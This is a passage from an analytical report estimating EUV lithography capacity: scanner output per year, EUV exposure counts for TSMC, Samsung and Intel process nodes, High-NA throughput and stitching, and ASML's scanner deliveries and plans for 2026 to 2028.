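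These appear to be the latest public figures for standard EUV scanners. ASML's long-term goal for its High-NA scanners is 93% availability (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*). ASML would probably aim higher if its standard scanners were already doing much better than that, so 90% to 95% is a fair assumption for the standard scanners today. All of these figures come from ASML, which sells the machines, and none of them includes the track.

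At this level, there is little left to gain. Raising availability from 90% to 95% would add at most 6% to output.

### Exposures per scanner

ASML has also published the total number of wafers its customers have exposed on EUV scanners, which measures output directly. In slides from 2023, Maas and colleagues show this total rising from 59 million to 111 million during 2022. That year, the number of scanners ASML had shipped rose from 127 to 181. Dividing the year's 52 million exposures by the average of 154 scanners gives 338,000 per scanner.

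The 52 million wafers in this total must be passes through a scanner, as in "wafers per hour". If they were finished wafers with ten EUV exposures each, the average scanner would have run at nearly 390 wafers per hour, more than twice the rating of the fastest model then in use.

The same calculation for other periods gives the following.

| Period | Exposures (millions) | Average number of scanners shipped | Exposures per scanner, yearly rate | Exposures per scanner per hour |
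|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 | 40 | 150,000 | 17 |
| 2020 | 16 | 69 | 230,000 | 26 |
| 2021 | 33 | 106 | 310,000 | 36 |
| 2022 | 52 | 154 | 340,000 | 39 |
| First quarter of 2023 | 13 | 186 | 280,000 | 32 |

The calculation treats the chart's totals as year-end figures, and other publications support that. SemiWiki's 2020 report gives 53 scanners and more than 10 million exposures at the end of 2019, the same as the chart. ASML's *A 20-year dream becomes reality* confirms that the company shipped 26 EUV scanners that year. For the end of 2020, *ASML smashes sales record after shipping 100th EUV system* (2021) quotes the company's total of 26 million, which also matches the chart. SemiWiki's figure of about 70 million for the first quarter of 2022 is a little above the 59 million at the end of 2021, as expected.

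Two of the published figures don't fit the others. ASML said that 9 million exposures took place in the fourth quarter of 2020, which would be more than in the average quarter of 2021, when the fleet was about 30% larger. Cutress's yearly figures imply a total of around 2 million at the end of 2018, while the chart shows 4 million. If Cutress is right, the average for 2019 was closer to 200,000 per scanner than 150,000. Neither problem affects the 2022 average, though rounding in the totals could shift it by about 2%.

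The count of scanners is less certain. The chart includes only the NXE:3400B and later models. ASML had shipped 85 of these by the end of 2020, but it had by then celebrated its hundredth EUV scanner, so the chart leaves out about 15 older machines. These were slow, and customers had bought many of them for development. If all 15 were still running in 2022, the average would fall from 340,000 to about 310,000.

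Higher availability explains only part of the rise in exposures per scanner since 2019. Going from 75% to almost 90% availability would raise output by about a fifth, and faster models added roughly another fifth. Together these give a factor of 1.4, but the actual rise was a factor of 1.7 to 2.3, depending on which figure for 2018 is right. The rest probably came from customers running more production wafers on scanners they had bought before they needed them.

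### The best scanners and the 45,000-wafer rule

The same slides show what a scanner can do under good conditions. In February 2022, an NXE:3600D exposed more than 3,000 wafers in a day for the first time, and in June one averaged more than 2,900 a day for a week. At its rated 160 wafers per hour, the model would expose 3,840 a day, so the record week reached 76% of the rating. A year at the record week's pace would come to 1.06 million exposures, three times the fleet average. According to SemiWiki, the NXE:3400B's records two years earlier were 2,700 wafers in a day and an average of 1,900 a day for a week.

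A scanner's output over a year is a better test than its output over a week, because it includes the maintenance. Only one scanner exposed more than 500,000 wafers in 2020, compared with 15 in 2021 and 51 in 2022. Those 51 scanners, a third of the fleet, made at least 25.5 million of the 52 million exposures in 2022, so the rest averaged at most 260,000 each. The average of 340,000 combines these two quite different groups, and few scanners may have been close to it.

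ASML's rule of thumb, one scanner per EUV layer for every 45,000 wafer starts a month, works out at 540,000 exposures a year per scanner. This appears to overstate what a scanner does, even though a company that sells scanners might be expected to understate it. The 2022 average was 37% below that figure, and at most 51 scanners can have reached it.

Around 2020, Chen tested the rule, which requires 1,500 wafers a day from each scanner, against what was known of two customers. Chen found that figure about right for Samsung, assuming 30 scanners, nine EUV layers and a target of 150,000 wafer starts a month. For TSMC's N5 process, the result was closer to 1,000 a day. These inputs are weak, because Chen later conceded that both companies had fewer than 30 scanners, and another forum member thought Samsung's target far too high. ASML's totals for 2020 imply an average of only about 630 wafers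 per scanner per day.

SemiAnalysis, Patel's research firm, has estimated that ten scanners can support about 15,000 wafers a month on TSMC's N3 process. If each wafer takes about 20 exposures, as Patel's mask count suggests, each scanner makes about 360,000 exposures a year, which is closer to the fleet average. The estimate is undated and refers to the source power and uptime at the time, so it probably describes the same generation of scanners as ASML's data.

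### Why the average is so low

Part of the answer is that ASML counts scanners when they ship. Installing and calibrating one takes up to six months, according to the contract chipmaker GlobalFoundries, cited in *TSMC* (Cutress, 2020). This delay makes a large difference for 2022, when the fleet grew by 40%. If every scanner started production six months after shipping, an average of 126 were in use that year, and each made about 410,000 exposures, or 47 an hour.

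Some of those 126 scanners were not used to make chips for sale. ASML's map of EUV locations includes IBM's site in Albany and imec. Cutress wrote in 2020 that Intel might be using its scanners only for early tests, and that he had seen predictions that Intel owned at least ten. If 15 scanners across the industry were doing research and pilot work and made hardly any exposures, the other 111 would have averaged about 470,000 exposures each.

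That is close to the rule's 540,000, but the scanners of 2022 were faster than those the rule was made for. Based on ASML's shipments of each model, their average rating was probably about 135 wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm², compared with 112 for the NXE:3400B. If they had been as busy as the rule assumes, they would have made about 650,000 exposures each. Installation and research therefore explain less than half of the difference. Doses above 30 mJ/cm² and scanners left idle for lack of wafers may explain some of the rest.

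Output per scanner also differs widely between owners. AnandTech's *TSMC Manufacturing Update* reported in 2021 that TSMC had half of the world's installed EUV scanners but had processed 65% of all EUV wafers. If the same shares held in 2022, TSMC's scanners averaged about 440,000 exposures each that year and everyone else's about 240,000. The 65% is a cumulative share, so it partly reflects TSMC's early start. But the queueing formula would also predict the highest loading at a large company with many scanners in each fab and enough orders to fill them.

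TSMC reported a similar improvement, telling a conference that each of its scanners exposed twice as many wafers a day in 2023 as in 2019. It also said that its total EUV output had grown 30-fold on ten times as many scanners, which would be a threefold increase per scanner. Both claims could be true if many of its 2019 scanners arrived during that year and added little to its total. TSMC credited the gain partly to changes in its dose and resist, so its engineers used less light per wafer even as features shrank.

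Demand had weakened by early 2023. The fleet exposed about 13 million wafers in the first quarter, slightly fewer than in an average quarter of the previous nine months, even though ASML had shipped 40 more scanners since the middle of 2022. Output per scanner fell from 39 to 32 wafers an hour. Installation delays can't explain this, because the drop is about as large after allowing six months to install each new scanner. In January 2024, Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said the industry was still working through the bottom of the cycle, according to Evertiq.

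Slack of this kind is normal over the long run. *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) puts the long-term utilisation of chip fabs at around 80%. This figure compares wafers made with a fab's capacity, which already allows for maintenance and sensible loading. It is therefore not an estimate of how much of the year a scanner spends exposing wafers. It can be used to estimate likely output in an average year from a practical ceiling, but not to lower the ceiling itself.

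Patel and Ahmad also point out that ASML expects 10% of the world's capacity to be "inefficient" by 2030, as governments pay for local fabs and more contract chipmakers compete. They calculate that this could bring average utilisation down to about 73%. The projection covers every kind of chip, but utilisation of EUV scanners would also fall if the industry spread them over more sites with a few machines each.

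### What scanners probably achieve today

ASML does not seem to have published a total exposure count for standard EUV scanners since the one for early 2023, though it still announces counts for its High-NA machines. The available evidence suggests that use of the standard scanners has risen. ASML's *2024 Financial performance section* attributes part of that year's growth in service revenue to higher utilisation at certain customers, and the report for 2025 again mentions customers using their lithography machines more. Both statements cover DUV as well as EUV. In July 2026, ASML said that revenue from service and upgrades had come in €300 million above its forecast for the quarter because customers wanted more output from the scanners they had, which suggests that those scanners were not sitting idle.

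Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*, from September 2025, probably repeats older figures. It reports that TSMC's output of EUV wafers rose 30-fold over six years while its number of scanners rose tenfold, the same multiples that TSMC gave for 2023.

There is no new total, so the table applies each level of performance in the older data to a current machine, an NXE:3800E rated at 220 wafers per hour. The percentages compare average output over every hour of the period with the rated speed at 30 mJ/cm².

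| Level of performance | Share of rated speed | Exposures per tool-year for an NXE:3800E |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 average, all shipped scanners | 29% | 560,000 |
| 2022 average, allowing six months for installation | 35% | 670,000 |
| 45,000-wafer rule, applied to the NXE:3400B | 55% | 1,060,000 |
| Record week of an NXE:3600D | 76% | 1,460,000 |

The 2022 averages are too low to serve as a practical ceiling, because they include research machines and scanners without enough work. An estimate based on the separate losses is close to the rule. If a scanner is available 90% of the time and runs production wafers for 85% of that time, its utilisation is 76.5%. At doses of 50 to 60 mJ/cm², the speed factor is 0.75 to 0.66. The NXE:3800E would then make between 970,000 and 1.1 million exposures a year, before subtracting rework and test wafers.

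The loading and the doses are assumptions, so the agreement with the rule is only weak evidence for it. About 1 million exposures per tool-year is a reasonable estimate for a scanner of this model in a busy, well-run fab, though no published total yet shows a whole fleet reaching it. For a forecast of more than 1.5 million to be right, the average scanner would have to run all year at a higher fraction of its rated output than the record holder did in its best week.

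## How many EUV exposures each process node needs

Analysts estimate that a wafer needs about 14 EUV exposures on TSMC's N5 process and about 25 on the first version of N3. If a busy NXE:3800E makes a million exposures a year, it can therefore support about 71,000 N5 wafers a year, but only about 40,000 N3 wafers. Chipmakers rarely publish exposure counts, and most available estimates come from a few analysts and trade reporters.

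### Layers, masks and exposures

Published figures for EUV use may refer to layers, masks or exposures, and writers often treat the three as interchangeable. The three counts are equal if the fab prints every layer in one exposure.

Suppose a metal layer has lines that repeat every 24 nm, a distance called the pitch. ASML states resolution as half the pitch, so a standard scanner with a resolution of 13 nm can print lines down to a pitch of about 26 nm in one exposure. A 24 nm pitch is too fine for that, so the fab puts every other line on one mask and the remaining lines on a second, which gives each mask a pitch of 48 nm, well above the limit. It exposes the wafer with the first mask, etches the pattern, applies new resist and exposes the wafer again with the second mask. This single layer therefore takes two masks and two exposures.

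A process with 12 EUV layers, three of them double-patterned in this way, needs 15 exposures. Using 12 instead of 15 in the output identity would overestimate the number of wafers by 25%.

Mask counts are usually a better guide, but they don't always match the number of exposures. A wafer that is reworked is exposed again with the same mask. On a High-NA scanner, two masks may each print half of a large chip, and ASML then counts the two halves as one wafer when it rates the scanner's speed.

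### Which layers move to EUV first

Feature size alone did not determine which layers fabs moved to EUV first. *The Impact of EUV on the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a forecast from around 2018 by Jones, who runs the cost-modelling firm IC Knowledge, lists how a 7 nm process without EUV would print each kind of layer. The fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, had the tightest pitch, at about 30 nm. Jones nevertheless expected them to stay on DUV even at 5 nm, except perhaps for the step that cuts them to length.

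Fins are long parallel lines, and a fab can multiply such lines without more exposures. It prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the originals, which leaves two lines for each one printed, or four if the fab repeats the process.

Contacts and vias (the holes that connect one level of wiring to the next) are harder to print because they sit at irregular positions, so the fab has to spread them over several DUV masks, three per layer in Jones's example. Using EUV for five such layers replaces 15 DUV exposures with 5 EUV exposures and cuts the total masks from 83 to 73. Jones estimates that each exposure takes a day and a half, including the steps around it, so a wafer finishes about 15 days sooner. EUV also places the holes more accurately because the fab no longer has to align three masks with one another. Jones did not expect EUV to save money at first.

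Pellicles were another reason to start with contact and via layers. The pellicles of the time blocked a lot of light, and Jones thought fabs might manage without them on those layers but would need them for metal layers.

Jones expected the tightest metal lines to switch to EUV next. Line doubling with DUV produces straight lines in one direction, while a single EUV exposure can also print lines that turn corners. With these layers, the total reached nine EUV layers in place of 23 DUV ones. For a 5 nm process, Jones expected 11 or 12 EUV layers, and 70 masks in all instead of 111.

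Analysts still infer EUV counts in much this way. They take the pitch of each layer from a company's papers or from chips they have cut open, work out how many DUV exposures it would need, and assume that the company uses EUV where that number is too high. This method can't predict when a chipmaker will choose to use EUV on fewer layers. TSMC's first EUV process, N7+, seems to have had only four or five EUV layers, about half of Jones's nine, while N5 had slightly more than Jones expected.

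### How TSMC cut exposures between N3 and N3E

The first version of N3, often called N3B, is the best-known case of heavy EUV use. *Samsung's 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (TrendForce, 2024) gives it up to 25 EUV layers, citing AnandTech. The AnandTech article, *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* (Shilov, 2023), cites the investment bank China Renaissance and SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis puts the number at about 25, almost double that of N5. *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (WikiChip Fuse, 2023) gives 25 as its own estimate without explaining how it was derived. The figure therefore comes from at most three sources, which may not be independent, and none of them is TSMC.

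TSMC did describe what it changed for N3E, the cheaper version that most customers were expected to use. It said that three critical layers that had needed double patterning now took a single EUV exposure. Read literally, that reduces the count from 25 to 22. WikiChip Fuse assumes that each "layer" meant a set of lines together with its vias, which would remove six exposures and leave 19. Shilov, citing the same two firms as before, also gives 19. That makes 19 the better estimate, but 22 is still possible. The 25 must be a count of exposures, because printing a layer once instead of twice would not change the number of layers.

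N3E probably still uses EUV double patterning on some layers. WikiChip Fuse gives its minimum metal pitch as 23 nm, which is finer than the 26 nm that a standard scanner's quoted resolution allows. The sources disagree, though. Shilov says N3E eliminated EUV double patterning. Byrne, in *N3E Will Be TSMC's Main 3nm Node*, writes only that it has fewer double-patterned layers, and a SemiWiki forum poster argues that the tightest metal still needs it.

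N3E's simpler process made it less dense than N3. According to Shilov, N3 fits 1.7 times as much logic into an area as N5 does, and N3E fits 1.6 times as much. The cell that stores one bit of on-chip memory (SRAM) grew from 0.0199 to 0.021 square micrometres, the same size as in N5, and the spacing between transistor gates grew from 45 to 48 nm. James notes in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* that TSMC recovered some of the lost density through design techniques, such as letting designers mix transistors with different numbers of fins. A later version, N3P, shrinks the whole pattern by 2%, which raises density by 4%. It keeps N3E's design rules, so it probably needs no extra exposures.

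Going from 25 exposures to 19 lets the same scanners process 32% more wafers, if every exposure takes equally long. For a chip made entirely of logic, the lower density reduces the gain to about 24% more chips. The real gain was probably smaller, because a single exposure that prints a dense pattern needs more light than either of the two easier exposures it replaces. If, for example, the six new single exposures needed 60 mJ/cm² and all the others 30, the total time per wafer on an NXE:3800E rated at 220 wafers per hour would fall from 409 to 361 seconds. That would allow 13% more wafers, or about 7% more chips.

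TSMC had motives other than saving scanner time. N3B was expensive and hard to make with good yield, and Kevin Zhang, a TSMC vice president, told Shilov's publication that N3E would have a better yield and be less complex.

### Counts for other nodes

WikiChip Fuse's percentages also imply 14 EUV layers for N5, since it describes 25 as nearly 80% more than N5 and 19 as 36% more. It adds that N5 had three times as many EUV layers as N7+, which implies four or five for N7+. Trade reports usually give four for N7+ and five for N6, a related process.

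For N2, Live in the Future's *ASML Just Announced 30% More EUV Capacity* (2026) gives 20 to 22 EUV layers without naming a source. In 2023, WikiChip Fuse forecast a much smaller increase at N2 than at N3B, which would be consistent with that range. Samsung's numbers are a reason to allow for more. According to the Korean outlet TheElec, cited by TrendForce, Samsung's 3 nm process has 20 EUV layers, its 2 nm process has 30% more, in the high twenties, and its 1.4 nm process will have over 30. A range of 20 to 28 layers would be reasonable for N2. Output at 28 layers is 29% lower than at 20.

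A16, TSMC's successor to N2, has no published exposure count. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC has said it will use standard EUV scanners with multi-patterning for A16 and the later A14. The number of exposures is therefore more likely to rise than fall.

Intel has not given an EUV exposure count for its 18A process either. Cutress writes in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (2026) that Intel designed 18A around standard EUV and multi-patterning. Some 18A layers can now be exposed on either a standard or a High-NA scanner, so two 18A wafers may need different numbers of exposures.

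| Process | EUV exposures per wafer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7+ | 4 or 5 | implied by WikiChip Fuse; trade reports say 4 |
| TSMC N6 | about 5 | trade reports; weak |
| TSMC N5 | about 14 | implied by WikiChip Fuse; analyst estimate |
| TSMC N3 (N3B) | about 25 | estimates by up to three analyst firms |
| TSMC N3E | about 19, possibly 22 | analysts' reading of a TSMC statement |
| TSMC N2 | 20 to 22, possibly more | Live in the Future, unsourced; weak |
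| TSMC A16 | unknown | TSMC has stated only that it will use standard EUV |
| Samsung 3 nm | about 20 | TheElec, cited by TrendForce; press report |
| Samsung 2 nm | 26 to 29 | same report |
| Intel 18A | unknown | Intel has named no number |
| Samsung DRAM, sixth 10 nm-class generation | up to 7 | same report as for Samsung 2 nm |
| SK hynix DRAM, same generation | 5 | same report |

The table treats reported layer counts as exposure counts, which is necessary for the N3 figures. If TheElec counted layers and Samsung double-patterns some of them, Samsung's true exposure counts are higher.

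DRAM, the working memory of computers and AI processors, needs far fewer exposures than logic. In 2022, Mike Lercel of ASML told SemiWiki that a DRAM chip has about eight critical layers, and that multi-patterning some of them could eventually bring the total to ten EUV exposures per wafer. A DRAM wafer with five to seven exposures uses roughly a third as much EUV capacity as an N3E wafer.

Memory makers have some choice in how much EUV they use. *ASML Dilemma* (Patel, Koch and Graphein, 2023) argued that Samsung had lost its lead in DRAM partly by adopting EUV too early, while Micron made the densest DRAM in the world with DUV alone. EUV has since become cheaper per exposure, and ASML's *Annual Report 2025* credits this for a marked increase in its use for DRAM that year. The average exposure count for memory therefore depends on the year and the mix of manufacturers, and will probably rise.

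### Why High-NA scanners have half-size fields

High-NA EUV could reverse the rise in exposures for the finest layers. Its resolution is 8 nm, or a pitch of 16 nm, so a single exposure can print patterns that a standard scanner has to split. At a 2025 conference, Intel described a metal layer for which one High-NA exposure replaced three standard ones and a sequence of more than 40 process steps (Patel and Koch, 2025, *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share*). In Intel's older method, one exposure prints lines that the fab then doubles in number, and the other two trim the lines and add the wider features.

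The finer resolution comes with a smaller field. Light reaches an EUV mask at an angle, and a larger numerical aperture means a wider cone of light and steeper angles. Van Schoot, Lok and colleagues (2023) show in *The High NA EUV exposure tool* that the mask's mirror coating reflects poorly beyond about 11 degrees. ASML kept the angles at the mask small enough by shrinking the image eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other. A mask of the usual size therefore covers only 26 by 16.5 mm of the wafer instead of 26 by 33 mm.

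The scanner has to print twice as many fields when each is half the size. To make up for this, ASML built faster stages, with about four times the acceleration for the mask and twice the acceleration for the wafer.

The largest AI processors are much bigger than the new 429-square-millimetre field. Their designers can divide them into smaller chips or have the fab stitch two fields together. In stitching, each of two masks carries half of the chip, and the two images must align to well within a nanometre wherever a wire crosses the seam. Patel and Koch report that Intel and ASML consider the alignment good enough for stitching to carry no penalty. Patel and Koch themselves expect restrictions on what designers can place near the seam, and doubt whether all of Intel's potential customers will accept stitching.

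### The two speed ratings

The current High-NA model, the EXE:5200B, is rated at 175 wafers per hour without stitching and 135 with it. Without stitching, which Tom's Hardware labels AA, one mask prints the same image in every half-field on the wafer. With stitching, which it labels AB, two masks print different halves of each chip.

*Throughput simulations of the two-mask stage for high-NA EUV scanners* (2024) explains why AB mode is slower. The scanner holds one mask at a time, so it prints the first half of the chips on many wafers, then loads the second mask and runs the same wafers again. The lower AB figure makes sense only if it counts wafers with both halves printed, since a pass that prints half the fields should be quicker than one that prints them all. On that reading, a wafer takes 20.6 seconds in AA mode and 26.7 in AB mode, and the extra six seconds go mainly to handling the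 wafer twice and changing masks. The same paper proposes a stage that holds both masks, which was about 1.5 times as fast in simulations.

The two modes also explain an apparent drop in the scanner's throughput. In December 2025, van Gerven's *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* (2025) gave 175 wafers per hour as a test condition. In September 2026, TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026) said the scanner had reached 135 wafers per hour in acceptance testing. TrendForce also lists 135 as the AB rating, so the scanner has probably not slowed down.

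Without stitching, the High-NA EXE:5200B is about as fast as the latest standard scanner, the NXE:3800E, at the same dose. The EXE:5200B is rated at 175 wafers per hour at 50 mJ/cm², a dose at which the NXE:3800E would process about 164. Live in the Future makes High-NA look slower than it is by comparing the 175 with the NXE:3800E's rating of 230, which assumes a lower dose.

### When High-NA saves scanner time

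The comparison below uses the NXE:3800E's rated speed of 220 wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm² and the EXE:5200B's two rated speeds at 50 mJ/cm². All times are in seconds per wafer for one layer.

| Standard exposures replaced | Time on standard scanners | Time saved without stitching | Time saved with stitching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4 | −4.2 | −10.3 |
| 2 | 32.7 | 12.2 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 28.5 | 22.4 |

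Replacing two standard exposures with High-NA saves time, and replacing three saves about half the time or more. One High-NA scanner does the work of 2.4 standard scanners when it replaces triple patterning without stitching, but only 1.2 when it replaces double patterning and needs stitching.

Patel and colleagues argue that dose requirements rise so steeply as features shrink that two standard exposures of coarser patterns can be faster than one High-NA exposure of the fine pattern. If we roughly assume that light reaches the wafer at the same rate in both machines, two standard exposures at 30 mJ/cm² take as long as one High-NA exposure at about 94 mJ/cm², or about 72 mJ/cm² with stitching. Those doses are high, but the finest layers of the 2030s could need them.

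ASML and imec point out that High-NA produces a sharper image, which reduces the dose. In imec's *High NA EUV lithography*, the dose falls by about 60% for holes at a pitch of 29 nm. Van Schoot and colleagues show a smaller reduction for holes at a pitch of 32 nm, from 63 to 57.5 mJ/cm², though the variation in hole size also fell by 28%. These results don't settle the argument with Patel and colleagues, because they compare the same pattern at two apertures, while Patel and colleagues compare a fine pattern with two coarser ones. But they suggest that High-NA might occasionally be worthwhile even when it replaces only one exposure. For example, a layer that needs 60 mJ/cm² takes 24.7 seconds on the standard scanner, while an unstitched High-NA exposure at 50 mJ/cm² takes 20.6 seconds.

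Replacing standard EUV exposures with a single High-NA exposure can save time but still cost more. Patel and Koch report an IBM estimate that one High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as a standard one. This is consistent with the scanners' ratings, since a High-NA scanner costs nearly twice as much and needs about 1.26 times as long per wafer. On cost alone, High-NA therefore makes sense when it replaces three or more exposures. Patel and Koch find only a few such metal layers in Intel's planned 14A process.

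For layers that need two standard exposures, High-NA saves scanner time but costs more. A fab with enough standard scanners would keep using two exposures. A fab that can't get enough might pay more to save time, if it can get High-NA scanners. It may not be able to, because ASML builds both types largely from the same modules, so each High-NA scanner it builds may mean one fewer standard scanner.

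### High-NA in factories so far

High-NA scanners were available 84% of the time in July 2026, and ASML aimed to reach 90% in the fourth quarter, according to van Gerven. A good standard scanner is available 93% of the time. Despite this gap, using a High-NA scanner to replace two standard exposures saves capacity, but only about 10% if stitching is needed.

Ten High-NA scanners were running at four customers in September, with three more on the way. By mid-July, High-NA scanners had exposed more than 1.35 million wafers, up from ASML's figure of more than 400,000 at the end of 2025. If ten machines exposed the roughly 950,000 wafers added in that period, each averaged about 20 an hour. That is close to the rate of standard EUV scanners in 2019 and far below either throughput rating.

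Intel made most of the exposures. In July, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was using High-NA to print selected 18A layers in some of its Panther Lake laptop processors, and was shipping them to customers. Intel has qualified these layers on both High-NA and standard EUV scanners and reports the same yield on each. It says this increases the output of its existing machines, but has not said which layers it prints this way or how many. By September, Intel had processed more than a million High-NA wafers, a total that ASML (2026) says includes wafers used for machine tests and research.

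The 18A process does not need High-NA. Cutress sees Intel's use of it there as practice for 14A, since Intel can fall back on standard scanners if something goes wrong. Intel plans early production of 14A for 2027, but has said it could make 14A without High-NA. Despite Intel's progress, not everyone is convinced that High-NA scanners are ready for heavy use. An article on SemiWiki describes hard-to-find mask defects and pellicles that may warp under the stronger light.

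Memory makers are preparing to use High-NA too. SK hynix installed an EXE:5200B in a DRAM fab in 2025, and Samsung has announced plans to use High-NA for future DRAM, according to ASML (2026). DRAM chips fit in the half-size field, so the scanner can expose them without stitching, at its faster rated speed.

ASML plans to narrow the gap between the two ratings with the EXE:5400E, which should reach 210 wafers per hour without stitching and 180 with it. That should happen by the end of the decade according to TrendForce, or in 2032 or 2033 according to Tom's Hardware. Masks twice as long as today's would remove the need for stitching by letting the scanner print a full-size field, and Intel estimates that they would raise productivity by 23% to 50%. But mask makers would have to replace most of their equipment. ASML and TSMC are aiming for a pilot line for these masks by 2031 and use in production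 by 2033.

TSMC intends to start using High-NA in volume production in 2030, according to ASML. Until then, its production wafers, including those for N2 and A16, will need standard scanners for every EUV exposure.

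## How many EUV scanners exist and how many are being added

By the end of 2025, ASML had delivered about 320 standard EUV scanners. It expects to ship about 65 more in 2026, plans about 85 for 2027 and is looking into building 110 or more in 2028. In October 2026, it said this output would still fall short of customer demand in 2027 and 2028.

### Scanners delivered so far

The table adds up ASML's yearly deliveries. The figures up to 2022 are shipments from the chart by Maas and colleagues, which starts with the NXE:3400B and leaves out about 15 older machines. Those for 2024 and 2025 come from *Financial performance*, a chapter of ASML's 2025 annual report.

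| Year | Standard EUV scanners added | Total at year-end | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2018 | 27 | 27 | shipments |
| 2019 | 26 | 53 | shipments |
| 2020 | 32 | 85 | shipments |
| 2021 | 42 | 127 | shipments |
| 2022 | 54 | 181 | shipments |
| 2023 | about 50 | about 231 | estimate |
| 2024 | 42 | about 273 | sales in ASML's accounts |
| 2025 | 44 | about 317 | sales in ASML's accounts |
| 2026 | about 65 | about 382 | ASML's forecast |
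| 2027 | about 85 | about 467 | ASML's plan |
| 2028 | about 110 | about 577 | under investigation at ASML |

The figure for 2023 is a guess based on the years before and after. ASML shipped nine scanners in the first quarter of 2023, but shipments vary too much to estimate a year from one quarter. In 2020, it shipped two in the first quarter and 14 in the third. If the guess is off by ten scanners, the total for 2025 is off by about 3%.

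ASML counts a scanner in its accounts when it recognises the revenue, which can be some time after shipping. A few scanners may therefore appear twice where the two series meet, which partly offsets the omission of a few that shipped late in 2025.

The table excludes High-NA scanners. ASML recognised sales of two in 2024 and four in 2025, so they have added little to the total.

### How many of them are making chips

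A scanner takes up to six months to install. At 65 deliveries a year, about 33 scanners would be in transit or being installed at any time, so about 350 of the 382 would be ready for use at the end of 2026.

Because of the six-month delay, the average number of scanners at work during a year is roughly the total shipped by the end of the previous year. For 2022, this estimate is 127, compared with 126 when calculated from quarterly shipments. The estimate is about 317 scanners for 2026, 382 for 2027 and 467 for 2028. Using the same year's year-end total instead would give a figure at least 20% too high in each of those years.

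Even the shortcut may give a slightly high figure for 2027, because ASML's 2026 deliveries are weighted towards the end of the year. Evertiq reports that ASML expects fourth-quarter sales of €14.2 billion to €15.2 billion, which is about a third of the year's total. If EUV deliveries follow the same pattern, about a third of the 65 scanners will not start printing wafers until the second quarter of 2027.

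Some EUV scanners are in research centres and pilot lines and don't make chips for sale. If there are still about 15 of these, the number that seemed plausible for 2022, an average of about 300 scanners were available for production in 2026.

The table also includes every scanner shipped since the NXE:3400B came out, on the assumption that all are still running. Retirements are hard to track from outside the industry: ASML sold 25 used lithography systems in the first three quarters of 2026, but its results don't show how many, if any, were EUV scanners. Chipmakers short of capacity have little reason to scrap a working machine, though one short of floor space might replace an old scanner with a new one twice as fast. If the 27 oldest scanners were all retired by the end of 2026, the count would fall by 7% and the fleet's rated capacity by about 5%.

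### The plans for 2026 to 2028

ASML raised its plans several times in 2026. In April, it expected to deliver at least 60 standard scanners that year and to be able to make at least 80 in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65, planned to increase it by 30% for 2027, and said it was investigating "another 30%" for 2028.

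The second 30% increase starts from the 2027 level, so capacity would go from 65 scanners to 85 and then to 110. If both increases were 30% of the 2026 level, capacity would reach only 104. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, confirmed the higher number when he spoke of a 110-scanner scenario on the July results call, transcribed in Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

The plan for 2027 is much firmer than the one for 2028. By July, ASML had nearly all the orders it needed to fill its 2027 capacity. For 2028 it had many orders, but fewer than 110. Dassen said the company was preparing anyway because its customers' forecasts were so strong. In September, JPMorgan analysts met him and wrote that ASML was looking for ways to make more than 110 in 2028, according to *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

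On the July call, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company had the capacity to meet demand, although demand was still changing. By October he expected planned supply to fall short in 2027 and 2028. "So we have to do more," he said, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers were already asking to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

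ASML has not said how large the shortfall is. The best clue is an estimate for TSMC by the investment bank TD Cowen, which LaPedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* quoted in July. TD Cowen expected ASML to deliver 88 EUV scanners in 2027 and thought TSMC might get 38 of them, against a demand of about 45. If every customer were short by the same proportion, total demand for 2027 would be about 104 scanners. That figure could be too high, because customers who expect a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need.

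ASML plans the same 30% increases for its immersion DUV scanners, the most advanced DUV type, starting from about 130 in 2026. New fabs need both EUV and immersion DUV scanners.

### Why unit counts understate growth

ASML delivered 44 standard scanners in 2025, only two more than in 2024. Yet in July 2025, ASML (2025) expected its leading customers to add about 30% more EUV capacity that year than in 2024. For both to be true, the average scanner delivered in 2025 had to be about 24% faster than the average one delivered in 2024.

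That fits what ASML was selling. In 2025, it delivered mostly NXE:3800Es, rated at 220 wafers per hour. A scanner 24% slower would process about 177 wafers per hour, about the average of an even mix of NXE:3600Ds at 160 and early NXE:3800Es at 195.

The same thing should happen in 2027. Dassen said that 30% more scanners would provide about 45% more wafer capacity, because the 2026 deliveries include NXE:3600Ds, while the 2027 deliveries will be NXE:3800Es and the faster NXE:3800F. His figures imply that the average scanner delivered in 2027 will be about 11% faster than the average one delivered in 2026. If NXE:3800Fs make up no more than a quarter of the 2027 deliveries, the figures also suggest that between a quarter and a third of the 2026 deliveries are NXE:3600Ds.

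These percentages compare the capacity added in one year with the capacity added the year before. The whole fleet grows more slowly. The 44 scanners added in 2025 increased the world total by 16%. If the earlier scanners were rated at about 150 wafers per hour on average, total rated capacity grew by about 24%, not counting upgrades.

### What limits ASML's output

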